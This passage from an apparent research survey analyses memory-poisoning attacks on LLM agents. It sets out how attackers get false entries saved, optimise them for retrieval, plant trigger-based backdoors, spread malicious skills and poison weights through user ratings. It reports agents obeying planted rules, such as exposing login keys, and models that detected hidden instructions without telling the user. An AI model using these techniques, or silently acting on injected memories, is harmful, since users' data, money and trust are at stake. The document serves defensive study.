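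This is consistent with MINJA's injection rate of over 95%. With Llama, the injection rate stayed at almost 100% even though the attack never succeeded. The agent accepted the poisoned records but then followed the legitimate ones. For GPT-4o-mini, Sunil and colleagues report that the injection rate fell from 100% to about 26%, which they attribute to retrieval selecting the poisoned records less often, so those records may well have remained in the store. Legitimate records seem to protect an agent mostly after the memory write, when they compete with poisoned records for a place in the context.

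Dong and colleagues had seen a milder form of the same effect. When they raised the number of other users' questions from 25 to 100, attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second medical dataset it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on the shopping task it barely changed. But their extra questions did not mention the victim, while two of the six records in the later study did. Their attacker also had 15 questions with which to poison the memory, while the attacker in the later study's main comparison had two. Dong's agent selected records by similarity of meaning, and Sunil's by how many letters would have to change to turn one question into another.

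The later study is also small. It used one pair of patients, and although it describes 50 differently worded attacks, some of its percentages, such as 6.67%, are not possible shares of 50, so the number of runs behind them is unclear. Sunil and colleagues infer that an attack on a real hospital system, with its millions of records, would be very difficult. This inference is too strong, because most of those records would concern other patients and would not compete with the poisoned ones. A patient with a long history in the agent's memory may be fairly well protected, but a patient nobody has asked about before has no good records there to compete. The attacker could also send many more questions, although Sunil and colleagues note that this might attract attention.

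## How an assistant comes to save a false entry

An attacker's text has no lasting effect until the memory writer (W) saves something from it. How often that happens depends on the model, the wording of the attack and the software around the model. For GPT-5.5 alone, published injection rates range from 0% to 100%.

### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four "write channels" by what triggers a save and who decides what the entry contains.

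The simplest way to make an assistant save a false entry is to tell it to remember something false. When the assistant receives a request to remember something, it stores the content as given. Developers intend this feature for users, but a web page can contain the same kind of request, and the assistant cannot reliably distinguish it from one the user wrote. In one example, a page contains an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, and the assistant skips it from then on. Typically, once the assistant decides to save an entry, nothing checks it before it is stored.

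Many agents, including OpenClaw, also have standing instructions from the developer to save whatever seems relevant or important. Anything the model reads during a task can then lead to a save, and the model decides what to keep and how to word it. Because the instructions are vague and the model easily loses track of which source a statement came from, an attacker can get a false statement saved by making it look worth keeping, without mentioning memory. The attacks in *ZoneClaw* (2026) also give a reason why the claim will be useful later, so that saving it looks like routine upkeep. One of them puts the false claim in an inbox along with details that the agent has good reason to record, such as a project's code name.

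Attackers can also exploit the summaries that some agents make and keep when a conversation approaches the context limit or the session ends, a step known as compaction. The software triggers the save, and the summarising prompt and the model together determine what is saved. These prompts typically do not tell the model to treat a web page's claims differently from the user's. An attacker can make a document long enough to force a summary while the false claim is still in the context, and can repeat the claim in different words so that it seems important. Unit 42's attack on Amazon Bedrock also worked through a summary, but used forged markers instead of repetition.

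Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, or skill. Unlike a saved fact, which only informs later decisions, a skill tells the agent what to do. The agent writes the skill in response to something in the work itself, such as a new sequence of steps that succeeded or an error it recovered from. Suppose a file describes how to set up a data pipeline and includes a step that fetches settings from the attacker's server. That step can end up in the skill, because nothing inspects the skill before the agent saves it. Some agents also revise their skills after use and treat every run that ends without an error as confirmation that the skill works, so later versions may come to depend on the attacker's step.

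### Commands and plain facts

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, to measure how well such attacks work. In each case, the agent does an ordinary task with material that contains the attacker's text. A judge model then checks whether the agent's memory holds the attacker's entry or a paraphrase of it. If it does, the agent answers a related question in a new session, and the judge checks whether the answer reflects the entry. The team tested two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

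Attack success, which is an injection rate, averaged 50.46% across the two agents. Retrieval success averaged 41.05%. Despite its name, retrieval success is the share of saved entries that changed what the agent later said or did.

| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: acted on, if saved | Hermes: saved | Hermes: acted on, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
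| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated until a summary picks it up | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False statement of fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past task | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Extra step in a reusable procedure | no such feature | no such feature | 58.33% | 61.67% |

The overall averages describe neither agent well. Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives an overall success rate of about 43% on Hermes and about 5% on OpenClaw. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference comes from their software. Hermes is much more permissive about what it saves, and 2,200 characters, less than a page of text, trigger compaction. It also loads its saved memory into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves saved memory only when the model calls a search tool.

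Dash and colleagues also separate payloads that look like commands from those that look like plain facts. A command-like payload contains signs such as "remember", "from now on" or a condition for saving. A fact-like payload might be a sentence in a network guide telling users to re-enter their passwords at an address that belongs to the attacker. The sentence looks ordinary, so a filter has very little to detect. On OpenClaw, command-like attacks led to a save 44% of the time on average and fact-like ones 20%. On Hermes, the figures were 68% and 65%. A cautious saving policy therefore seems to help most against fact-like payloads.

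The division is less clear than these averages suggest. Dash and colleagues count repeated claims as command-like, although their example only states the same falsehood three times. On OpenClaw, a direct command was less successful than a false record of a past task. The most successful attack there was the command that took effect only once the user said yes, a method Rehberger had used against Gemini. The user's reply probably makes the save look authorised.

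The test cases for e-mail, Slack and web browsing put the attacker's text in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction not to trust it. Many real agents receive no such label, so these cases may understate the risk. However, a newer model might resist attacks that worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

### Seven hundred documents and six models

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the save step on six models released in the first five months of 2026. They paired 700 documents, including news articles, court rulings, program code and e-mails, with 700 false memories. Of the memories, 500 were behavioural and contained a made-up preference, belief or personal detail, for example that the user owes money on several credit cards. The other 200 called for actions, such as sending every backup to a server the attacker controls. In each test, a user asked an ordinary question about the document. The attack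 counted as a success only if the saved entry had the meaning the attacker intended.

The researchers wanted a single template that would work with any document and any false memory. One model proposed wordings, and a small stand-in assistant processed documents that contained them. A critic then explained why the unsuccessful wordings had failed, and the first model tried again. After about 200 iterations, the researchers had 30 promising candidates. They kept the one that did best against Claude Haiku 4.5 and then Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025. It ends the document with a note, written as if by the user, that asks the assistant to save the false entry.

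The tests covered both model-managed memory, in which the assistant's own model saves the entries, and an external manager like Mem0. The external manager receives the user's question and the assistant's reply but never the document, so it can save the false entry only if the assistant repeats it in the reply.

| Model | Model-managed, behavioural | Model-managed, action | External manager, behavioural | External manager, action |
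|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |

One figure is uncertain: the paper's appendix twice gives DeepSeek's model-managed behavioural rate as 82.2%.

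Searching for a good template made the attack much more successful. An older attack, which hid the false memory in a fake customer review, worked on GPT-5.5 in only 4.2% of behavioural cases. It never worked on Sonnet 4.6 in the model-managed design.

Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model in every column, even though the researchers had chosen their template by testing it on two older Claude models. It still saved almost two thirds of the false preferences, beliefs and personal details, but only 13 of the 200 entries that called for an action, and none that asked for openly malicious steps, such as installing a back door. A false preference looks much like the entries that a memory feature is meant to save, so safety training is less effective against it.

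The models also differed in what they told the user when they saved nothing. Sonnet 4.6 often told the user why, explicitly refusing in 41.9% of these cases for behavioural entries and 61.2% for actions. GPT-5.5 explicitly refused in 0.4% and 2.0%, and otherwise nearly always answered the question without mentioning the attack. In some tests with added defences, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 identified the hidden instruction in their reasoning but did not warn the user, who would have had no reason to distrust the document. When Sonnet 4.6 did save a false entry, it typically announced the save at the start of its reply, which gave the user a chance to check.

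Ordinary entries already in memory had little effect on most models' injection rates. This fits Sunil and colleagues' finding that legitimate records help mainly after a false entry has been saved. Using documents in 20 other languages also made little difference, though the attacker's note stayed in English.

The external manager lowered the rate in every pairing, because two models had to go wrong instead of one. The size of the reduction depends on which model is the manager. In a smaller test on 70 documents, Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five different managers. Across all six assistants, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false entry in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2026, in 63.8%, the highest rate of the five. Flash-Lite was also the manager in the main experiment, so a company that chose a stricter manager could expect lower rates than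 those in the table.

### The same model in different software

A model's injection rate also depends on the software that shows it documents and lets it save memories. Pulipaka and colleagues showed this by running three models in one another's set-ups. A set-up consists of the developer's instructions, the memory tool, the place where stored memories appear and the format of uploaded documents. Each cell covers 100 tests, half behavioural and half action.

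| Model | ChatGPT-style set-up | Claude-style set-up | Gemini-style set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 went from almost always saving the false entry to almost never saving it, with no change to its weights. One possible reason is the document format. ChatGPT's set-up shows an uploaded document as bare text, so the model can mistake a note at the end for the user's own message. Claude's set-up puts the document inside labelled tags, and Gemini's puts it in a structured record with the file name.

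However, the swap changed everything at once, so it cannot isolate the cause. A separate test of 20 wordings provides some evidence against the document format as the cause. Starting the note with a forged end-of-document marker changed the average injection rate by less than five percentage points on each of the three models tested. The phrasing mattered far more. On GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, a direct request to save worked about 96% of the time or more, a conversational request to remember worked 57% to 73% of the time, and a brief note or casual aside worked less than 9% of the time. OpenClaw's low rate for false statements of fact in MPBench follows the same pattern.

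The template may also work better in ChatGPT's set-up because it uses the name of ChatGPT's memory tool. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro still saved 80% of the entries in its own set-up. But the 3% figure may understate the risk of using GPT-5.5 in Claude's software, because an attacker targeting that combination would search for a template that suited it.

The save rate still depends on the model. In the permissive ChatGPT-style set-up, Sonnet 4.6 saved 56% of action entries, GPT-5.5 saved 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved 100%. But in the e-mail experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the full attack succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in most scheduled checks. Those attacks used different false memories and messages trained for the purpose, so the results are not directly comparable, but they make it hard to give a single injection rate for Sonnet 4.6 or any other model.

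### The check on live websites

The companies do not publish every detail of their products, so Pulipaka and colleagues rebuilt the set-ups partly from leaked developer instructions. They found no memory tool in the leaked text for Gemini, so they added a simple one of their own. They then tried 25 attacks by hand on each of the four assistants' live websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false entry in 24 of the 25 attacks, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16.

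The result of 24 out of 25 (96%) comes from selected attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory, so it shows that the laboratory imitated the product well. Multiplying this figure by the laboratory rate gives an estimate of how often a fresh attack would succeed. For Sonnet 4.6, the estimate is roughly 61% for behavioural entries and 6% or 7% for actions, though the figure for actions rests on only six live attempts.

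Gemini's result is harder to interpret. In several runs, it replied that it could not form memories, although the feature was switched on. In others, it reported saving a memory that did not appear in the list of memories. Gemini's laboratory rates are therefore the least certain to reflect how the real product behaves.

### Agents that keep their memory in project files

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can keep their memory in ordinary text files in the user's project folder. One main file, called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, enters the context at the start of every session. The agent reads other files when they seem relevant, and it can edit all of the files. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied such files in a workspace they built for a fictional software engineer. Under the workspace's rules, the agent had to save anything that might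 be useful later, immediately and without asking.

Even with this permissive policy, the researchers could not reliably use outside content to make the agents overwrite their own memory files. They suggest that the agents treat these files as more privileged than other text.

This seems to contradict the near-perfect rates of Pulipaka and colleagues, who also tested GPT-5.5, but the two studies were designed differently. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model a tool whose only purpose is to save facts about the user, so a request to save one looked routine. In the coding workspace, the agent would have had to change a file of working rules, which is a more unusual request. The effort behind the attacks may matter even more. Pulipaka and colleagues used the winner of a long automated search, while Gadgil and colleagues describe only preliminary attempts and do not report how many they made,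 how they worded them, which models they tried or how often they failed. Training had made a similar difference to the e-mail attacks of Zhang and colleagues. The coding result therefore suggests that simple attacks tend to fail on these agents, but a better one might still succeed.

A later experiment supports this caution. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenClaw quiz questions with a request hidden in the middle. The request was to remember a rule, such as inviting a certain address to every new calendar event. Claude Code saved the rule in 66.9% of trials and OpenClaw in 73.7%.

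Claude Code's software does not prevent such saves by itself. But Huang and colleagues ran it with two DeepSeek V4 models from 2026 and Qwen3-Max from 2025, not with Anthropic's own models, which may be more resistant. They also counted any write to the agent's lasting memory, whereas Gadgil and colleagues tried to change particular files.

The format of the material also mattered. In Claude Code, the injection rate was 91.4% when the question came as plain text, 61.9% as a PDF and 47.5% as an image. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes straight into the conversation, while the agent has to open a PDF or image with a tool and is then more likely to treat the contents as untrusted. In a separate comparison on Claude Code, requests written in the first person, as if by the user, led to a save 83.0% of the time, compared with 48.1% for impersonal requests. On OpenClaw, the two kinds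 of request led to saves at almost the same rate.

Gadgil and colleagues had mostly failed to get false rules saved, so they put them into the files by hand and ran each test ten times. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, from the first half of 2026. One rule told the agent to add code that prints the user's private login key. Haiku 4.5 obeyed in 80% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 30%, while the two newer models never did. A rule to install an outdated software package with known security holes worked more often. Haiku 4.5 obeyed it in every run, Opus 4.7 in 90% and GPT-5.5 in 80%. GPT-5.5 also obeyed a rule to recommend a particular credit card in every run, while Opus 4.7 never did.

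An agent could refuse to follow a rule but still leave it in the file. Opus 4.7 identified the credit-card rule as a probable attack and offered to delete it, but the rule was still in the file at the end of nine of ten three-session sequences. When the outdated-package rule was the only one planted, GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but in one case it copied the installation instruction into AGENTS.md, where it would have more influence because that file loads in every session.

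*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (October 2026) includes a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its researchers also wrote the malicious files themselves, so the results do not show whether Sonnet 5.5 would have saved such text. The files urged two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, to leave out security checks. They changed the share of secure solutions by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer, while OpenCode, running other models, almost never did.

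## How a false memory is recalled, acted on and copied

Suppose an assistant has read a poisoned web page and saved a false note that its user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. For the attack to work, the assistant must retrieve the note and follow it when the user later exports a file. In experiments, both steps usually succeed when the user's request is related to the false note and seldom when it is not. Some memory systems also retrieve a note far more often than others, and some make new copies of it.

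### Choosing what to bring back

The simplest method of recall is to load every saved entry into the context of each new session. Pulipaka and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example. A false entry is then present in every new session, and its effect depends only on whether the model acts on it.

Retrieval by similarity is common where the store is larger. An embedding model turns each text a into a long list of numbers, the vector e(a), so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system scores each entry m against the query q by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

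sim(m, q) = e(m) · e(q) / (‖e(m)‖ ‖e(q)‖)

It then returns the k entries with the highest scores. Without a minimum score, it returns k entries even if none is relevant.

An attacker can write for such a system. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model reword each false entry to raise its average similarity to a list of likely questions q₁, …, qₙ:

(1/n) · Σᵢ sim(m, qᵢ)

A second model rejected rewordings that changed the meaning. The attacker only needs to guess roughly what the user might ask about, without seeing her memory or her future questions.

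In the third method, a separate language model reads the query and all the saved entries and picks the useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model. The selecting model's job differs from that of the external manager described earlier, which decides what to save.

The table gives the range of retrieval rates across six assistants for false entries already in memory. Behavioural entries state something false about the user, and action entries call for the assistant to do something.

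| Entry and query | Second model chooses | Similarity, top 15 | Similarity, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural, related query | 90–95% | 97–99% | 90–92% |
| Behavioural, unrelated query | 3–8% | 34–44% | 3–6% |
| Action, related query | 94–98% | 100% | 100% |
| Action, unrelated query | 13–18% | 99% | 98–99% |

All the methods nearly always find an entry related to the query. They differ most on action entries unrelated to the query, and similarity search still returns the false entry almost every time in that case. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the general resemblance between requests to an agent and instructions about how it should work. The other 40 to 60 entries were ordinary facts about a user, so the attacker's entry may have been the only one that read like a work instruction. An agent with many genuine instructions in its memory might retrieve the false one less often.

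### Acting on what comes back

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the usage rate by putting false entries directly into memory and starting new sessions without the original document. They ran 200 conversations of three to six turns for behavioural entries, and 200 tasks in a simulated OpenClaw workspace for action entries. Half of each set was related to the false entry. A judge model classified each result by whether the entry had influenced it.

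| Model | Behavioural, related | Action, related | Action, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 85% | 80% | 11% |

The usage rate was 0–6% for behavioural entries and unrelated queries. According to the results, the 60–89% range for related actions is also a usage rate, although the paper's introduction calls it a retrieval rate.

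A model that rarely saves false entries may still use them often. Sonnet 4.6 saved fewer false entries than any other model, yet it used 69% of the related behavioural ones, more than either GPT model. Entries that called for stealing data were among the hardest to get saved, but once they were in memory, agents acted on them more often than on any other kind, in 44% to 67% of tasks depending on the model.

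Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to "contextual assimilation". A false entry works best when it looks like useful background, because memory features are meant to use such background. An invented health condition, for example, can constrain every meal plan while the model still appears to give the user exactly what she asked for. Results also varied by type of work, with agents acting on the false entry in 90% of server administration tasks but only 9% of social media tasks.

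When agents did not act on an entry, they usually ignored it without comment. Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 49 of its 200 tasks, and the other models did so in between 1 and 12. An ignored entry stays in memory, and the agent can retrieve it again when a later request is more closely related to it.

### From a poisoned document to a harmful action

The chance that one attack succeeds in one later session is the product of three rates:

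P(success) = injection rate × retrieval rate × usage rate

The retrieval rate has to be the rate among saved entries, and the usage rate the rate among retrieved ones. For action entries, a related task and an external manager that does the saving, the results for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 give:

GPT-5.5: 0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.35

Sonnet 4.6: 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.03

So about 35% of attacks on GPT-5.5 would succeed, compared with about 3% on Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first factor.

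Pulipaka and colleagues also followed individual entries through all three stages for five of the models. In related action tasks, overall success ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, as expected from the product above, but GPT-5.5 reached 65%, almost twice its product. This was mainly because GPT-5.5 saved 79% of the false entries in this test, against 46.5% with the external manager. Starting the calculation from GPT-5.5's 91.5% injection rate in model-managed memory gives 69%, close to the measured result.

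The agreement for Sonnet 4.6 is partly luck. Only 3 of the 100 attacks on it led to a save, and the model then retrieved and used all three entries. With so few cases, the true usage rate could be much lower. But the rare entries that get past a cautious model may also be unusually plausible, which would make the model more likely to act on them later, an effect that multiplying average rates would miss.

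In unrelated tasks, the overall success rate was at most 5% when a second model chose the entries. For similarity search, Pulipaka and colleagues estimate a rate of up to 27.5%. That figure, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, is probably too high because it assumes that Gemini would use entries found by similarity search as often as those the second model had picked as relevant, of which it used five out of 12. When every entry was in the context, relevant or not, only 7% of the attacks on Gemini succeeded.

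### One poisoned observation and many later tasks

These figures are for a single later session, but a false entry can stay in memory for months. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed poison over longer periods in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark of 155 trajectories. Each trajectory is a series of tasks that an agent does in separate sessions with one shared memory. In 93 of them, all the tasks belong to one field (office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack). Another 31 mix the four fields and contain up to 60 tasks. The last 31 repeat the mixed tasks after a long history of harmless conversations.

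The attacker acts only once, normally during the first task, by adding text to something a tool returns to the agent. The attacker might want the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel. After each session, the memory system processes a record of what happened.

Yang and colleagues compared five systems. A-MEM writes a note on each session and links it to related notes. Graphiti builds a network of facts about people and things. Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Memora also links facts to the sessions they came from. Letta has searchable archives and a small core memory included in every session's context.

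When the attack was plainly worded, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Yang and colleagues then had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improve the wording for each system using feedback from practice tasks. The share rose in all five systems, to between 9% and 46%.

Much of the variation arises between saving and retrieval. Graphiti saved the improved text every time but retrieved poison in only 31% of later tasks, compared with 93% for A-MEM and Memora. Graphiti stores the whole session but returns only the facts it has extracted, which can leave out the attacker's instruction. Memora, by contrast, can follow a harmless fact back to the session it came from, which contains the poison.

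Here too, an attack could fail even after the agent's memory system retrieved the poison. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, Letta returned poisoned memories in every later task, but the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 15% of them.

### Persistence and propagation

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which poison can reach a later session. In persistence, the system retrieves a poisoned entry that it created or altered right after the attack. In propagation, it retrieves a poisoned entry that it created or altered after some later session. Suppose a false note makes an agent send $10 to the attacker while paying a bill. The agent also stores a record of that session, so the next time it pays a bill, it may retrieve both the original note and the record of the earlier transfer.

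A session that retrieves poison is attributed to persistence alone if it retrieves original poisoned entries but no later ones, to propagation alone if it retrieves later ones but no original ones, and to both if it retrieves both kinds. Each share is a fraction of all the sessions that retrieve poison. The results below are for the improved attack in trajectories from one field.

| System | Persistence only | Propagation only | Both | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected at least once |
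|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37.2% | 13.3% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 62.7% | 17.5% | 19.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 46.5% | 0.6% | 52.9% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 53.9% | 4.3% | 41.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

All five systems made new poisoned entries. In three of them, at least half of the sessions that retrieved any poisoned entry retrieved a new one. Fewer sessions retrieved only new ones, because a session that retrieved a new entry usually retrieved the original too.

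Improving the attack raised the share of sessions with propagation by 15 to 31 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries together make an instruction look like an established practice. This is plausible, but the cause could also run the other way, since an agent that obeys more often leaves more records of having obeyed. An experiment that deleted the copies and kept the original would help distinguish these explanations.

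Letta's last two figures are almost equal, which suggests that the instruction affects most tasks if it gets into core memory, where it is present in every session, and few or none if it doesn't. Memora's poison reached more trajectories but affected fewer tasks in them.

### Whether a full memory dilutes poison

These trajectories start with an empty memory. After a year of use, an assistant's memory may hold hundreds of entries, and one false entry among them might seldom be recalled. Sunil and colleagues saw a similar effect in their medical agent, where six legitimate records greatly weakened the attack.

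To test the idea, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, totaling about 500 messages, before the first task. They then ran each of the 31 mixed trajectories with four attack goals.

| System | Later tasks that retrieved poison | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
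| Letta | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Every system retrieved the poison less often, and had a smaller share of tasks affected, with the history of harmless entries than in the same trajectories without it. The systems saved the poison about as often in both cases, so the protection came after the saving step. In A-MEM and Memora, retrieval fell by more than 30 percentage points because harmless entries took the poison's place in the context, while the chance that the agent acted on retrieved poison stayed at just over 10%.

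Dilution therefore helps, but how much depends on the harm. With Memora, the attacker's behaviour appeared in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of trajectories. Trajectories have about 21 later tasks on average, so the affected ones averaged two or three incidents each. Two or three unwanted hotel recommendations are a nuisance, but a single money transfer or file leak can do the damage the attacker wanted.

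The poison's effect also depends on whether the harmless entries arrive before or after it. Letta was immune when its memory was already full, possibly because the existing entries influenced what it promoted to core memory. But in the mixed trajectories that began with an empty memory, Letta was the only one of the five systems in which the effect did not fade. Its agent still did what the attacker wanted in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack. A new Letta user would therefore be at greater risk than an established one, and that risk would last.

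### Poison designed to survive

An attacker can prepare for a memory that holds many entries. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the false entry to a trigger, a short invented name that ordinary queries do not contain. The entry has no effect until a query includes the trigger. The method makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to keep names intact when they summarise or rewrite text. It also puts the trigger and the false claim in one coherent statement, so that the memory system does not save them as separate facts.

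The attacker chooses the trigger with the help of two quantities. Let x₁, …, x_B be texts that contain the trigger, μ the average of their vectors, and c₁, …, c_N the centres of clusters of ordinary text:

L_conc = (1/B) · Σᵢ ‖e(xᵢ) − μ‖²

L_iso = (1/(B·N)) · Σᵢ Σₙ max(0, δ − ‖e(xᵢ) − cₙ‖)

A low L_conc means texts with the trigger lie close together, so a query with the trigger lands near the false entry. L_iso adds a penalty whenever a text with the trigger comes within a distance δ of ordinary text, which keeps the false entry away from normal queries. In a test on a personal assistant with Mem0, the false entry was the top result for 98% of queries with the trigger. That share fell to 56% without L_conc and to 78% without L_iso.

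Adding more harmless records did little to stop this attack. When Wang and colleagues increased their number from 1,000 to 7,000, the single false record was still the top result more than 95% of the time.

Many memory systems also merge related entries, update old ones and forget those that seem unimportant. Wang and colleagues tested each operation over 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue after the attack. Between the 10th round and the 40th, attack success fell from 96% to 92% with merging, from 96% to 95% with updating and from 95% to 90% with forgetting. Merging did more harm to the legitimate memories, lowering the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 93% to 81%.

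Those success rates apply only to queries that contain the trigger, so the attacker must also get the trigger into a later query, for instance by hiding it in a document that the user asks about. The attacks in MemoryDojo needed no second step like this. Forty rounds of dialogue is perhaps a few weeks of use, which is too short to show what happens over a year.

The same study has further evidence that models act on what is in their memory. When a separate memory system saved the false entry, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 followed it for 88% of triggered queries. In the Hermes agent, where the model itself decides what to save, the attack succeeded only 12% of the time, mainly because Opus 4.6 seldom saved the entry.

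Poison can also consist of several entries that are harmless separately. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *MemPoison*, give an example in which the attacker mentions on separate occasions that a company has two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and that it has a certain address. The agent sends its work to the attacker's address only if it retrieves all three entries. Their 1,227 test cases include split entries like these, single false statements, and instructions that apply only in a certain situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report. Without defences, ten models gave the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases. Splitting an entry has a disadvantage for the attacker, because the agent must retrieve all the pieces together, which should be harder when its memory is full.

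### Agents that rewrite their own procedures

Propagation may matter most in agents that write and revise their own skills, the reusable procedures they follow in later tasks. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) describes the process as a loop:

S ← E(S, Hₜ)

S is the current set of skills, and Hₜ is the record of a batch of tasks the agent did with them. The evolver, E, uses this record to rewrite the skills, and the agent does the next batch with the new version. Poison in one batch can therefore influence the skills used in the next. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) points out that the evolver is a trusted part of the system, so what it distils from an attacker's input returns to the agent as guidance on how to work.

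The earlier warning that a revised skill may come to depend on the attacker's step is based on how such agents are designed. Dash and colleagues did not measure this effect over successive revisions.

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured a related process, in which a coding agent copies malicious code from one skill into another. Skills are small programs that the agent keeps in a library. For each task, the agent retrieves the most similar skills, then reuses one or writes a new one and adds it to the library. The attacker publishes a few malicious skills in a shared library. The malicious code spreads when the agent retrieves one of these as a model for its own skill and copies the harmful part, even if it never runs the original.

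Across six models and 153 programming tasks, the agents added a new malicious program in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. The libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious programs as the attacker had planted. The highest rate, 41.8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, fell to 11.1% without features that encourage copying, such as a request in a comment to reproduce the code exactly. Some copying therefore happens without encouragement. An attacker who wrote the programs' descriptions to suit one type of task could raise the rate to as much as 86.7%.

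Wu and colleagues also ran the agents for five rounds and removed the planted programs along the way. Three of the six models kept producing malicious programs. Qwen3 was the worst. In the fifth round, it still added one in 68% of tasks by copying programs it had written itself. The agent chose the names of these copies, so a search for the attacker's original programs would not find them.

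## How user ratings can plant false claims in a model's weights

A false claim in a model's weights can reach everyone who uses the model, unlike a false entry in the memory stored for one user. An attacker may need only prompts and the rating buttons to plant such a claim. Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this at MIT on small open-weight models in *LLM Hypnosis*. After training on the attacker's ratings, the models chose false statements in multiple-choice questions and wrote insecure code, but they rarely stated an invented fact in answer to an open question. The researchers did not test a commercial system.

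### How a thumbs up becomes a training signal

In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Ratings from the public can also contribute to that score. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the several already in use.

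Two newer methods use people's judgements directly in the loss, without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, needs only a label of good or bad for each reply, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons.

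Both methods compare the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen reference model, π_ref, which is usually a copy from before this training began:

h(U, y) = log [π_θ(y | U) / π_ref(y | U)]

U is the input and y is the reply. The value of h starts at zero and becomes positive if training makes the reply more probable, or negative if training makes it less probable.

For KTO, each example consists of an input, a reply and a rating f, which is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. If both kinds of rating have equal weight, the loss on one example is

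ℓ_KTO = 1 − σ(f · β · (h(U, y) − z₀))

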